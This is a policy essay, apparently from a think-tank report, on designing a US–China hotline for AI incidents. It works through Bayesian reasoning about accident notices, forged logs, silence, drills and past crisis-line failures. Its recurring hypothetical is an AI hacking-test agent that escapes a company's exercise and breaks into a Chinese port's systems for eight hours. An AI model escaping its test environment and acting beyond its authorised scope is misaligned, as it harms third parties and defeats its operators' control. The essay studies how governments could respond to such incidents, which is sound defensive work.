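Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it carries no penalty, whether or not it is true. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such a message can still be informative, but only as far as the sender and the receiver want similar things. Beijing does not know whether the port incident was an accident or an attack. If it was an accident, both governments want to avoid a needless fight, and a plain message could be enough. If it was an attack,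 the sender wants Beijing not to retaliate, while Beijing wants the truth.

Ruhl's example of cheap talk between the two militaries is from 2020, when Chinese commanders feared a surprise American attack and Milley reportedly told his counterpart, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." A general planning a surprise attack would have said that too. If the call reassured anyone, it was probably because the two men had dealt with each other for years and Milley had a reputation to lose.

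Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, shows how much a notice should change the receiver's mind. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

Suppose Beijing puts the chance that the port break-in was an accident at 30% before any message arrives. Suppose also that a government that has had a real accident gives notice 80% of the time, and a government that attacked on purpose sends a false notice 40% of the time. In 100 such break-ins, there would be 30 accidents, which produce 24 honest notices, and 70 attacks, which produce 28 false ones. Of the 52 notices, 24 are honest, so Beijing should raise its estimate to 46% after receiving one.

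Now suppose the sender also shuts the system down and hands over logs that the port can check. Honest senders do all of this 70% of the time, and liars manage it 5% of the time. The same 100 break-ins produce 21 honest cases and 3.5 dishonest ones, so about 86% of these cases are honest. This replaces the previous calculation because the 70% and the 5% already include the notice.

If liars always copy honest senders, they also send notices 80% of the time. The 30 accidents still produce 24 notices, and the 70 attacks produce 56. Real accidents therefore account for 24 of the 80 notices, or 30%, the same probability Beijing gave to an accident before it received a notice.

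A signal is evidence of an accident only to the extent that honest senders give it more often than liars do. The notice alone is twice as likely after an accident as after an attack, the notice with shutdown and logs is fourteen times as likely, and a notice that liars always copy is equally likely after both. Bayes' rule multiplies the receiver's starting odds by these ratios, so 3 to 7 odds of an accident become 6 to 7 after the notice alone and 6 to 1 after the notice with shutdown and logs. The result therefore also depends on how suspicious the receiver was at the start.

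| Chance of an accident before any message | After a notice alone | After notice, shutdown and logs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 42% |
| 30% | 46% | 86% |
| 60% | 75% | 95% |

A Chinese general who initially puts the chance of an accident at 5% would still think an attack more likely than not after seeing the shutdown and the logs, and that would be rational. The initial estimate would depend on the sender's record and on what the agent reached. An agent in a toy shop's inventory system looks more like an accident than one in a port's scheduling system, which a foreign navy might want to access.

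Beijing could make two mistakes here, punishing an innocent government or letting an attack go unanswered. If the probability of an accident is 86%, an accident is about six times as likely as an attack, so retaliating would make sense only if the second mistake were more than six times as bad as the first. At 46%, retaliating could make sense even if the two were equally bad. Beijing would rarely have to decide on the first night, though, so a notice that moves its estimate only to 46% can still be useful if it gives the port time to check the logs.

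### What a liar would find hard to copy

The result of the worked example depends on the assumption that a lying government could manage the shutdown and the logs 5% of the time. If it could do so 20% of the time, Beijing's belief that the accident was real would reach only 60%. It therefore matters what a government lying about the port would have to do or give up to take each step.

| What the sender does | What it costs a liar |
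|---|---|
| sends a notice the same evening | nothing |
| gives times and addresses that match the port's logs | nothing, since the attacker knows them |
| stops the agent | little if it already has the files, much more if it does not |
| pays for the damage | a small sum beside the value of a successful operation |
| hands over the full record of the test | a long forgery, in which one detail may clash with the port's logs |
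| lets an outsider question the engineers and the cloud company | several people have to tell the same lie |

Shutting down the agent is stronger evidence of an accident if it happens before the agent has reached anything valuable, because an attacker that has finished loses nothing by stopping. In the port case, the agent ran for eight hours and took the scheduling files, so stopping it at 19:00 gives Beijing little evidence about intent.

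Logs are better evidence, particularly those from before the break-in. An honest company can produce logs showing the hours its agent spent attacking the dummy network, the instructions it received and the moment it strayed onto the internet. AI models can write convincing fake logs, but the forger doesn't know everything the port's machines recorded. The port should therefore withhold some details of its own logs and check whether the American logs contain them.

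The company could easily make late forgery harder by including a hash of its log files in the first notice. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters the file. It reveals nothing about the contents. If Beijing sees the logs a month later, it can check that they are the same files the company had on the first evening. This would not expose a government that had prepared its forgeries before the attack.

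The full logs would also show Beijing how the company tests its models. To avoid this, specialists from a country both governments trust could read the logs and report only whether the logs match the notice. The governments would have to choose the specialists in advance, and agreeing on a country would be difficult.

None of these checks detects an accident that was arranged on purpose, because the logs are genuine and the engineers are honest. For that case, the receiver needs rules that work even if it never learns what the sender intended.

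### Rules that do not depend on believing the sender

The two governments should agree that **a notice gives no immunity**. The receiver may still retaliate, impose sanctions, prosecute or claim damages if it later decides that the account was false. EconoTimes pointed out on 17 November that public statements do not cover what happens after an alert, so a sender could still claim that its notice settles the matter. If notices did bring immunity, every attacker would send one, the liars' figure would rise from 40% to 80%, and all notices, honest or false, would lose their value.

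Honest governments may stay quiet about accidents if a notice exposes them to punishment. Reporting systems usually work by protecting the person who reports, as US aviation's confidential scheme does. If fear of punishment cut the share of honest governments sending notices from 80% to 40%, while the share of liars sending them stayed at 40%, a notice would be no evidence that an accident was real.

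But a regulator that protects a pilot can still inspect the aircraft and question the crew, and Beijing can do neither in an American lab. A narrower protection seems better, under which the receiver reacts no more harshly to an accident the sender reported than to one the receiver found itself. Prompt and accurate notices could also count in the sender's favour, as they do for companies under China's reporting rules.

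The receiver should also run its own investigation. A notice is a useful lead, but a dishonest sender could list four of the network addresses involved and omit a fifth to steer investigators away from it. Investigators should look hardest at whatever the notice leaves out, and they should not have to share what they find. American officials learned what the Chinese balloon was in 2023 by tracking it and recovering the wreckage from the sea, and they would have learned much less from China's statement.

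The receiver can fairly expect containment and compensation whatever the cause. Space law has a precedent in the 1972 Liability Convention, which the United States and China have both joined. It requires a country to pay for damage that its space objects do on the ground, even if nobody proves fault. In January 1978, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the search and clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981 without the two governments having to settle whose mistake it was.

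Something similar could cover the port's repair bill. In a voluntary channel, payment could be expected but not required, and a refusal to pay would lower the receiver's trust in the next notice. Payment is modest evidence of honesty at best. A rich government could write off the repairs as an operating cost, and the $32.5 million that Washington paid over the Belgrade embassy bombing did not persuade Beijing that it was an accident. Payment would still make it more expensive to stage an accident and spare the port the cost of a real one.

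Repeated accidents should count against the sender, even if no single one looks suspicious. Suppose Beijing thinks there is an 80% chance that Washington is honest. In any three months, an honest government has a 10% chance of an accident that hits something sensitive in China, and a government that uses accidents as cover has a 30% chance of producing one. After one such accident, Beijing's estimate falls to 57%. It falls to 31% if there is another in the next three months, and to 13% if there is a third in the three months after that.

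This rule would be unfair to the United States unless both sides adjusted it for how many agents each country runs, because American companies run a lot of hacking exercises and would have more genuine accidents. The cause matters as well. A dozen accidents with different causes might be bad luck in a new industry, but a third escape through the same open internet connection means that nobody fixed it after the first two. By then the receiver need not decide between malice and carelessness, because either would justify demanding that the tests stop until the company has secured the connection.

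### Whether attribution belongs in the channel

The precedents mostly support Koh and Elmgren's view that attribution should stay out of the channel. The 2016 warning was an accusation, and it got a denial. France needed four weeks to build a case against Iran, which is far too long for any incident line. If Bessent had sent his claim about Chinese models through the channel, Chinese officials would have spent days rebutting it and might have read the next American message as another accusation. Duty officers also have no authority to accuse a foreign government.

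An accident notice already contains an attribution, made by the sender about itself. If the rules let Washington write that an incident was caused by "a company's test agent, which nobody sent" but don't let Beijing reply that it doubts this, a false claim goes unanswered, and the sender can later point to a record that nobody contradicted.

A workable compromise is for the two sides to exchange evidence through the channel without ruling on whether the incident was an accident. The receiver could reply that the facts match its logs, that they do not match, or that it is still checking, and it could say which facts are wrong. Every acknowledgement, even of a notice the receiver believes, would include a fixed sentence stating that receipt does not mean acceptance, so nobody could take offence at it. The form should allow "not yet known" as a cause, so that an honest sender does not have to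 guess early and appear to have lied if the guess is wrong.

Governments can make accusations through diplomats, as France did when it summoned the Iranian ambassador. If Beijing decides after a month that the break-in at the port was deliberate, its embassy in Washington can say so. The duty officers should still keep exchanging addresses as long as a copy of the agent might be running, because the copy is equally dangerous to the port whether or not the break-in was deliberate.

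## When the other side stays silent

In the port case, Washington might never send Beijing a notice to check, because the company told nobody or because officials decided to keep quiet. Or Washington might send an honest notice the same evening and get no reply. Judging by earlier crises, either kind of silence is more likely than an elaborate lie.

### The record of the US–China lines

The United States and China have set up several crisis lines, including a presidential line in 1998, a military line called the Defense Telephone Link in 2008, and a cybercrime hotline in 2016. They added video to the military line in 2015, and their joint staffs signed a further dialogue agreement in August 2017 (Garamone 2017). But Freeman and McFarland (2026) argue in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that Beijing will negotiate such lines after a crisis but seldom uses them during one.

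| Year | Crisis | How Washington tried to get through | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Clinton phoned Jiang Zemin | no answer for several days |
| 2001 | American and Chinese planes collided near Hainan | the US ambassador phoned the foreign ministry | an answer after 12 hours |
| 2009 | Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship | a phone call | it rang unanswered, and officials spoke about 24 hours later |
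| 2016 | a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone | radio messages to the ship | the crew acknowledged them, then ignored them |
| 2020 | Chinese commanders feared a surprise attack | Defense Telephone Link | answered |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan | calls from the defence secretary and the top general | neither reached his counterpart |
| 2023 | an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon | Defense Telephone Link | refused |

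Accounts of the 2001 case conflict. Koh and Elmgren write that calls on the presidential hotline went unanswered. The National Interest's *Hotline Diplomacy is No Cold War Relic* reports that the Bush administration made twelve calls, all ignored. Freeman and McFarland describe a single call from the ambassador, Joseph Prueher, that went unanswered for twelve hours. The number twelve appears in both of the last two accounts, which suggests that one is a garbled copy of the other. Freeman and McFarland's looks more reliable because it names the caller and the office he called. If it is right, there is little evidence that anyone tried the presidential line.

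The 1999 case is firmer because Koh and Elmgren agree with Freeman and McFarland on it. Clinton and Jiang finally spoke a week after the Belgrade bombing. According to a 2021 Carnegie Endowment commentary, China suspended crisis channels after that bombing (which the commentary misdates to 1990), after the 2001 collision, and during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. But a US Institute of Peace study credits regular communication between the two capitals with calming the Taiwan Strait crisis. Both could be true if military contacts stopped while diplomats kept talking, which would slightly favour a civilian host for the AI channel.

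The 2009 case rests on the memory of one official, Kristen Gunness, who was advising the US Navy's leadership at the time. She described it to the Associated Press, whose report Fortune published as *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). The same report suggests that a call on the Defense Telephone Link does not need 48 hours' notice. According to the AP, one capital requests a call and the agreement gives the other 48 hours or more to respond, but nothing stops the two sides from talking immediately. A government may therefore stay silent for those 48 hours without breaking any rule.

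All the accounts agree that Beijing did not use the link in 2022 or 2023. Koh and Elmgren add that Beijing never formally suspended it in either case. A year after Pelosi's visit, Mara Karlin, a senior Pentagon official, was still complaining that China was "not enthusiastic" about opening channels (The Washington Times, 2023). Contacts then recovered for about a year, until China's defence minister declined to meet his American counterpart in November 2024 (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*).

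The 2016 cybercrime hotline is the closest thing the two countries have had to an AI incident channel. It grew out of Xi and Obama's September 2015 deal. According to a White House fact sheet from that summit, each side would respond promptly to the other's requests for information about malicious cyber activity. Ministers would review how quickly and how well the requests had been answered, and officials could use the hotline when a request got stuck. Freeman and McFarland confirm that the line opened in 2016. Hardly anything is public about how often it was used, and the ministers' reviews seem to have stopped after 2017. A few years of response times from specialists would be more useful to the designers of the AI channel than any of the generals' phone calls.

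The newest military arrangement is still a promise. After the September 2026 summit, the governments said their militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), and Wu reported the same commitment for the Associated Press. The militaries' crisis working group met in Washington on 2–3 November and discussed adding channels and communicating faster, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Chinese defence ministry confirmed the meeting in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026).

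On 15 November the Russian magazine Profile, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that disagreements inside the Trump administration were slowing the negotiations. The two sides had hoped to finish before the Shenzhen meeting. Xinhua's account of that meeting does not mention the memorandum, and neither government appears to have announced a signature since. The US side may therefore be responsible for the present delay. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, had announced new military channels a year earlier, according to AP's *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels*.

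In July, Pentagon official Alvaro Smith called communication between the two militaries "stronger than it has been in years" (Stars and Stripes, 2026). He may be right, but every line in the table worked well enough in calm periods.

### Why Beijing does not pick up

David Sedney, who negotiated the 2008 link for the Pentagon, told the AP that Chinese staff answered American test calls and thanked the callers for holiday greetings. When an American raised anything sensitive, the staff promised to check with their leaders, and then nothing happened. Freeman and McFarland attribute this silence to the risk that junior officials who deal with a foreign government on their own will be accused of foreign influence. Nobody wants to say anything until the top leadership has agreed on a position, which can take days.

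Silence of this kind is easy to misread. During the 2001 crisis, White House officials wondered whether Beijing was testing a new president. An American analyst who advised them told The Wire China that the collision looked like one pilot's behaviour, and that it put Jiang in a terrible position so soon after Belgrade. If the analyst was right, the Americans were waiting for leaders who had not made up their minds.

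At other times, a government stays silent to send a message. Ely Ratner, then an assistant secretary of defence, accused China in 2023 of closing channels to show displeasure and reopening them to show approval. Roll Call's *U.S. China Mil-to-Mil Ties Set to Reach Historic High* (2015) carried much the same complaint. Ignoring a call works as a signal only if the caller badly wants an answer, so American eagerness for these channels has made closing them more effective. Washington does this too. It froze high-level military contacts after the Tiananmen killings in 1989, and Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, cut them back after the 2001 collision.

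Chinese officials have a more principled objection, which gives Freeman and McFarland their title. American planes and ships operate close to China's coast, and Beijing wants them to leave. A hotline that helps both sides manage the aftermath of a collision makes those patrols less risky for the United States, so Washington may send more of them, much as a seatbelt might encourage a speeding driver. Michael Green, a former White House adviser on Asia, gave a similar explanation in the Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. The AP found that Chinese leaders also suspect Americans of wanting a hotline to talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation. With an AI channel, the equivalent suspicion is that Americans would falsely claim an incident was an accident.

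This objection also applies well to AI. A Chinese official could fairly say that sending a polite notice each time an AI escapes from an American hacking exercise reduces the consequences of careless testing. An engineer setting up an exercise probably doesn't think about the state of US–China crisis lines, but the company's executives and their regulators might. The best answer is that a notice does not excuse the sender. If the sender is still expected to pay for the damage and answer for repeated escapes, Beijing gives up nothing by reading the message.

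Chinese strategists also write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, according to Freeman and McFarland, and a quick call can waste that chance. They also point out that Beijing welcomed the American call in 2020, when it feared an attack. In the other cases the harm was done, or the Americans wanted something back, such as a crew or a drone. One success is thin evidence that Beijing answers when it can still prevent harm, but the pattern fits what officials would want. While the agent is still loose in the port, Beijing has good reason to read a message that explains how to block it. Once the agent has stopped and the press has reported the incident, answering could look like accepting an excuse. Beijing would probably be slowest to answer an American question about a runaway Chinese agent in Ohio.

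Most of the failures in the table involved ministers, generals or presidents, whose refusals make news. Nobody has tried a low-profile written channel between technical desks in a serious US–China crisis, so these failures are weaker evidence against such a channel than they first appear.

### Incidents that nobody reports

At 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Early on Monday, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. Managers first suspected a leak at their own plant. During the day, Swedish scientists found high readings elsewhere. The mixture of radioactive substances indicated a reactor accident rather than a bomb test, and the winds suggested that it had happened in the Soviet Union.

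When Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked whether there had been an accident, Soviet officials said they knew of none. At nine that evening, Soviet television admitted the Chernobyl accident in a statement of a few sentences. This was almost 68 hours after the explosion and about 12 hours after the alarm in Sweden.

The Soviet Union stayed silent about Chernobyl partly because officials did not know how serious the accident was. Managers at the plant at first reported that the reactor was intact, and a government commission reached the area only on Saturday evening. But by Sunday afternoon officials were evacuating the nearby town of Pripyat, so for more than a day they knew how serious the accident was and told no other government. A duty to notify would have addressed that later delay, but it would have done little about the first day, when people at the plant were passing bad information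 upwards.

Sweden could find out because other countries can detect fallout. The Covid-19 outbreak in Wuhan was a harder case because outsiders depended on what Chinese doctors and officials released. The International Health Regulations give a country 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) after it assesses an event as notifiable. They also require at least an initial reply within 24 hours when the WHO asks about an event.

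On 30 December 2019 Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals internal notices about cases of unexplained pneumonia. The notices leaked online, and ProMED, an outbreak-alert service, passed the news on. On 31 December the commission publicly reported 27 cases. The WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January 2020, and the government replied on 3 January, by which time there were 44 cases. Observers still dispute what these facts show about China's reporting.

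| Disputed point | In China's favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Did China tell the WHO about the outbreak? | the WHO's early statements said that its China office "was informed" on 31 December | the WHO's later timeline says that the office found Wuhan's statement on a website |
| Was the reply of 3 January on time? | a senior WHO official said that countries have 24 to 48 hours to verify a report | the regulations ask for an initial reply within 24 hours |
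| Did China hold back the virus's genome? | the government shared it on 12 January, within days of identifying the virus | Chinese laboratories had it about a week earlier, and a Shanghai team published it first |
| Did officials hide that it spread between people? | the early evidence was unclear | doctors had seen signs of it well before officials confirmed it on 20 January |

The heads of the US and Chinese disease control agencies also spoke by phone in the first days of January. Beijing cites this call as proof of openness, while American officials complained that China left their offer to send experts unanswered for weeks. Both can be accurate, since an early call does not guarantee answers to follow-up questions. In 2021 an independent WHO-appointed panel also faulted the international system, concluding that the WHO could have declared an emergency by 22 January, eight days before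 it did.

Wuhan police reprimanded doctors who had warned colleagues online, and this probably did more harm than any gap in the regulations. People who expect punishment for bad news will delay reporting it, so the national government may be the last to learn of it. American engineers who worry about lawsuits have a similar but weaker reason to delay.

Chinese officials have also had reason to complain about American silence. On 2 October 2021, the nuclear-powered submarine USS Connecticut hit an undersea mountain in the South China Sea. The US Navy announced the accident five days later without saying exactly where it happened. The Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of concealment and asked whether any nuclear material had leaked. The Navy said the reactor was undamaged, and it understandably wanted to get the submarine safely to port before announcing the accident. A government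 whose military AI agent had gone astray would similarly want to bring it under control before disclosing the incident.

### How to read silence

Suppose a day passes after the break-in at the port and Washington has said nothing. Beijing can judge this silence using the same invented figures as for a notice: a 30% chance of an accident, with notices after 80% of accidents and 40% of attacks. In 100 such cases, silence follows 6 of the 30 accidents and 42 of the 70 attacks. Only 6 of the 48 silent cases are accidents, so Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident falls from 30% to about 13%.

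But the 80% holds only if the government knows about the accident, and a company can take months to find one. If only half of the honest governments that would send a notice have heard from their companies by the first evening, the 80% drops to 40%, the same as for the liars. Silence then follows 18 accidents and 42 attacks, so Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident stays at 30%. Silence on the first evening is therefore not evidence either way, but an angry official may take it as proof of an attack.

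Beijing can improve matters by asking Washington, after the port has copied its logs in case the question tips off an attacker. Washington might truthfully reply that no company has reported anything and that CAISI is calling the labs. If Washington refused to say even that much, the refusal would be real evidence.

### Keeping the line in use

Governments usually keep a hotline from being neglected by sending routine traffic over it, and even hostile governments can do this. Staff of the Indian and Pakistani army operations chiefs use their hotline every week by custom, and the chiefs used it to arrange the ceasefire of 10 May 2025. Operators of the original Washington–Moscow hotline exchanged test messages every hour, including literary extracts chosen so that nobody would read a political meaning into them.

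Sedney's experience shows the limits of routine tests and holiday greetings. Beijing's staff answered them, but the line still failed when it was needed. Greetings only check that the equipment works and that the night staff respond. The AI channel needs messages that require the duty officer at the other end to find something out and get permission to share it. A weekly notice about a real but minor incident, with one question attached, would do this. The officer in Beijing would have to call a specialist, check a fact and send an answer, and the officer's superiors would get used to approving such answers while nothing was at stake.

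Drills should go further and run the whole chain, from a company's night phone to a port's security staff, a few times a year. The governments could agree on the week and leave the hour open. Every drill message would need a fixed heading marking it as an exercise, and the scenario should involve an invented port, because a drill about a real one would show the other side how its staff detect intruders. A government acting in bad faith could still time a real intrusion for the week of a drill, hoping defenders would ignore it, so staff must never dismiss an alarm on a live system because of an exercise message.

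Automatic acknowledgement deals with the problem of permission. Freeman and McFarland discuss Ruhl's proposal for a text-based line on which the receiver can confirm that a message has arrived without formally replying. A junior officer could then offer some reassurance without committing the government to anything. Two receipts would be better than one. A machine would send the first within seconds to show that the link works. The duty officer would send the second by pressing a button after opening the notice, under standing permission from leaders. Neither receipt would guarantee cooperation, since the crew in 2016 acknowledged the American radio messages and kept the drone anyway.

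The sender should also put everything useful in the first message rather than wait for either receipt. If someone in Beijing reads it on Saturday and leaders forbid a reply until Wednesday, the port can block the agent in the meantime.

A fallback line helps little when leaders have decided not to talk, because every line into their government then fails together, as the ministers' calls did in 2022. It helps much more with unrelated technical faults, since two lines that each break down 10% of the time will both be down only 1% of the time. A fallback for deliberate silence has to run through different people. The two countries' computer emergency teams could pass on the hostile addresses as ordinary technical data. Retired officers and academics are another route. Freeman and McFarland credit such unofficial contacts with telling the Pentagon in 2020 that Chinese commanders were afraid,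 which led to the call. The instructions for duty officers should specify when to switch, for example after 30 minutes without a human receipt.

Notification channels won't make a government report an incident it wants to hide. Moscow admitted to Chernobyl after Sweden had detected it, so the aim should be to make hidden AI incidents easier to detect from outside. Each government can run decoy systems that look like ports or water utilities but exist only to record who breaks in. Operators of public software libraries and cloud companies often see a runaway agent before any victim does, and a foreign testing institute may see one too. Both governments could encourage these organizations to warn those at risk without first seeking approval from Washington or Beijing. Decoys detect only agents that reach them, so they would miss stolen model weights or a near miss inside a lab.

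The last remedy is a clause to protect the channel when other talks stop. It should require each side to keep answering tests, acknowledging notices, and staffing the desk regardless of other disputes. A ban on suspending the channel over an unrelated dispute would have achieved nothing in 2022, because Beijing never formally suspended the Defense Telephone Link. A government that wants to leave would give six months' written notice. The Russian risk reduction centre is a partial precedent, since it kept answering its two-hourly tests after Moscow suspended New START.

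A clause cannot stop a government that is angry enough from going silent, but it does make silence a visible breach rather than a customary gesture. It also gives officials who want to keep the line open something to cite in their own ministries. The clause should bind Washington equally, since Congress or a new president could otherwise cut off the desk along with other contacts, as Washington let the Geneva talks lapse in 2025.

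### What an inspector could measure

Neither government will let the other inspect its desk, but each can score the other's desk from its own log, which records when a message left and when the receipt came back. The two sides can then compare figures at the next meeting of the standing dialogue. The targets below are suggestions, and the two-hour limit is roughly the time a well-staffed desk would need to translate a notice, call the port and clear a reply.

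| Measure | Suggested target | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the machine's receipt | under one minute | an empty room |
| Share of tests that a person answers within 15 minutes | 98% | staff who answer only tests |
| Slowest human answer in the past three months | under one hour | luck, if there were few tests |
| Share of drills that end in a correct factual reply within two hours | 90% | leaders who would overrule the staff in a real crisis |
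| Time from a real notice to "match", "no match" or "still checking" | two hours | a false reply |
| Share of known cross-border incidents that the responsible government reported before anyone else did | rising each year | incidents that nobody found |

The slowest answer belongs on the list because a long delay can be invisible in the average and the median. If a desk answers 51 weekly tests in five minutes each and one after two days, the average is about an hour and the median is five minutes. The two-day delay, the only result worth investigating, doesn't show up in either figure.

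Real notices alone will be too rare to show that the line works, so the number of tests matters as well. If a line fails a fraction *f* of the time, the chance that it answers *n* tests in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with a perfect record. After four answered messages, about as many as the American centre's cyber desk handled in a year, the true failure rate could still be over 50%. It could be as high as about 6% after a year of weekly tests, and about 0.3% after a year of one test per eight-hour shift.

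Perfect test results don't measure political will, as Sedney learned. The inspector should therefore score ordinary weeks and weeks of political tension separately. If the channel had been running when the United States tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November 2026, Beijing's response times on the 17th and 18th would have been the most informative figures of the year. In a crisis, Washington should not rely on a desk that slows from five minutes to five hours after every quarrel, and it would be much better to discover that delay through a test message. Chinese auditors should make the same comparison for Washington's desk after an incident such as the balloon.

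## Whether the channel is worth having with an insincere counterpart

If Washington evaluates the channel for a year and concludes that Beijing is probably using it for its own advantage, closing it might be a mistake. An insincere counterpart can still read an honest warning and act on it, so the decision depends on how useful those warnings are and how much harm Beijing can do with the channel.

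### The case for having a channel

Supporters usually begin by arguing that the channel is cheap if its desk goes into the State Department's existing watch centre. The published texts also don't require either government to hold back any AI system, which wins over people who oppose most other deals. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from a free-market American think tank, opposes any agreement with Beijing that limits AI, but considers crisis channels a worthwhile aim of talks because they would not constrain American development.

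Other supporters think rivalry makes a channel more necessary. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, worked to preserve America's lead in AI and expected the race to intensify. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, he calls it deeply irresponsible for the two countries to race ahead without discussing the risks. Kelly and colleagues want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before the first AI crisis.

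Unlike those two arguments, Ruhl's lost drone scenario addresses insincerity. An American warning about the drone would protect American sailors even if China would never send a similar one. The port case works the same way. Even if Beijing intended to report nothing about its own agents, it would want the American agent out of the port and would gain nothing by retaliating for an accident.

The United States can also benefit directly from helping China. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites two professors who compare the effects of a cyberattack on much of China's manufacturing to those of the Covid pandemic. An American warning that kept Chinese factories running would protect American companies that buy from them.

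Honest notices from one side are useful only if someone on the other side reads them. A written notice is more likely to be received than a phone call like the one Beijing refused after the United States shot down the Chinese balloon.

### The case against

Sceptics worry most about false reassurance. R Street cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union used it as cover to build one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, and countries that kept the treaty did not expect it. The comparison is loose because an incident channel bans nothing, but a channel could give similar reassurance. After two years without a Chinese notice, American officials might conclude that Chinese companies had not lost control of any AI systems. In the port case, an official in Beijing might put off disconnecting machines after being told that the agent was stopped.

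R Street also worries that talks drift into limits. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to cap their battleship tonnage. Japan withdrew in 1934, after the others had spent years planning their navies around the limits. The same drift could happen with AI, because some advocates of an "AI red phone" also want the two countries to slow frontier development together. However, a duty officer cannot agree to any limit, so moving from notices to limits would take a separate decision by the president. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. R Street's warning would matter if a later president thought differently.

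Senator Blumenthal objects to China as a partner, telling Semafor that the two countries were competing more than cooperating and that he was not sure China was trustworthy. The record of the military lines gives him some support. Freeman and McFarland found that Beijing negotiates such lines after a crisis and seldom uses them in the next one, so it can get credit at a summit for a line it later ignores. American officials can reduce this problem by withholding praise until notices arrive.

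### Chinese doubts

Chinese experts have a similar worry to Blumenthal's, that Washington wants to manage the rivalry on American terms. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University's centre for AI governance, supports incident reporting and crisis communication if they are reciprocal. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, she said in May that China would not accept a passive role in "frameworks defined unilaterally by the US". She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

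The agenda is a concern because, as Xiao notes, Beijing has asked for technical talks without politics but had not published its own aims for the dialogue by September, so American proposals filled the gap. Beijing could partly fix this by publishing its preferred threshold and its own draft of the form, which Washington would then have to respond to.

Beijing also takes a risk each time it sends a notice. Bessent has floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. If Beijing reported that a Chinese agent had got into the Ohio water utility, Washington could cite the notice as grounds for a ban. The American company in the port case has less to fear, since Beijing already keeps most American AI services out. The two governments could agree not to cite a notice as grounds for a trade restriction but still act on evidence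 they gather independently. Neither could check the other's private reasons, but a ban that quoted a notice would be an obvious breach.

### Bargaining over chips

Beijing could also demand concessions from Washington in exchange for using a channel. Chris McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Beijing sees the American wish for talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. He would pair narrow safety talks with tighter chip controls. His colleague Sebastian Mallaby would consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact, because the controls have not stopped China from building powerful AI. Paul Triolo expects harsh public language about Chinese AI to make technical talks harder.

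McGuire is more sceptical of concessions than of the channel. MacCarthy and Schonander quote his view that even tighter controls would not rule out cooperation on AI safety, and he wants export controls kept out of the talks. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, also supports talks and rejects any trade of chips for safety promises. So people who disagree sharply about chips can still agree on a channel, provided that it requires no concessions.

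So far the talks have not visibly delayed American controls. On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective immediately, on renting American computing power abroad. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reported that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users. Chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, will need additional licences.

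Nvidia's H200, the chip that Washington does allow China to buy, has also given Washington little leverage. Brookings' *Ball game's over* reported that none had reached the ten approved Chinese companies by mid-May, because Beijing objected to the purchases. In the same article, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that chip controls had not been a major topic at the Beijing summit. Bessent was still describing a "paucity of orders" in November, according to AsiaOne. Beijing may want better chips, but Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced one China could buy.

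One rule is limited evidence. The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive broke just before it, which made leniency awkward, and outsiders cannot tell whether the Commerce Department would have acted sooner without the summits. Pressure is more likely to affect the timing of controls than their content. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet four times in 2026, so a one-month pause before each meeting would cover about a third of the year.

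This is harder to police because Bessent leads both the AI talks and the trade talks. AsiaOne reports that he had voiced differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions. If a chip rule were delayed until after the Miami summit in December, outsiders could not tell whether he had wanted to protect the tariff truce or the incident channel. The new Board of Trade is less of a worry, because the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* describes it as confined to "non-sensitive goods", with AI and advanced chips outside it. The officials who run the incident desk should likewise have no part in chip licences or tariffs.

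### When the channel pays

A government can weigh these arguments against each other in a short calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the other side is sincere, *B* the gain from the channel if it is, *b* the gain if it is not, *c* the loss if it is not, and *k* the running cost. The channel pays if:

*pB* + (1 − *p*)(*b* − *c*) > *k*

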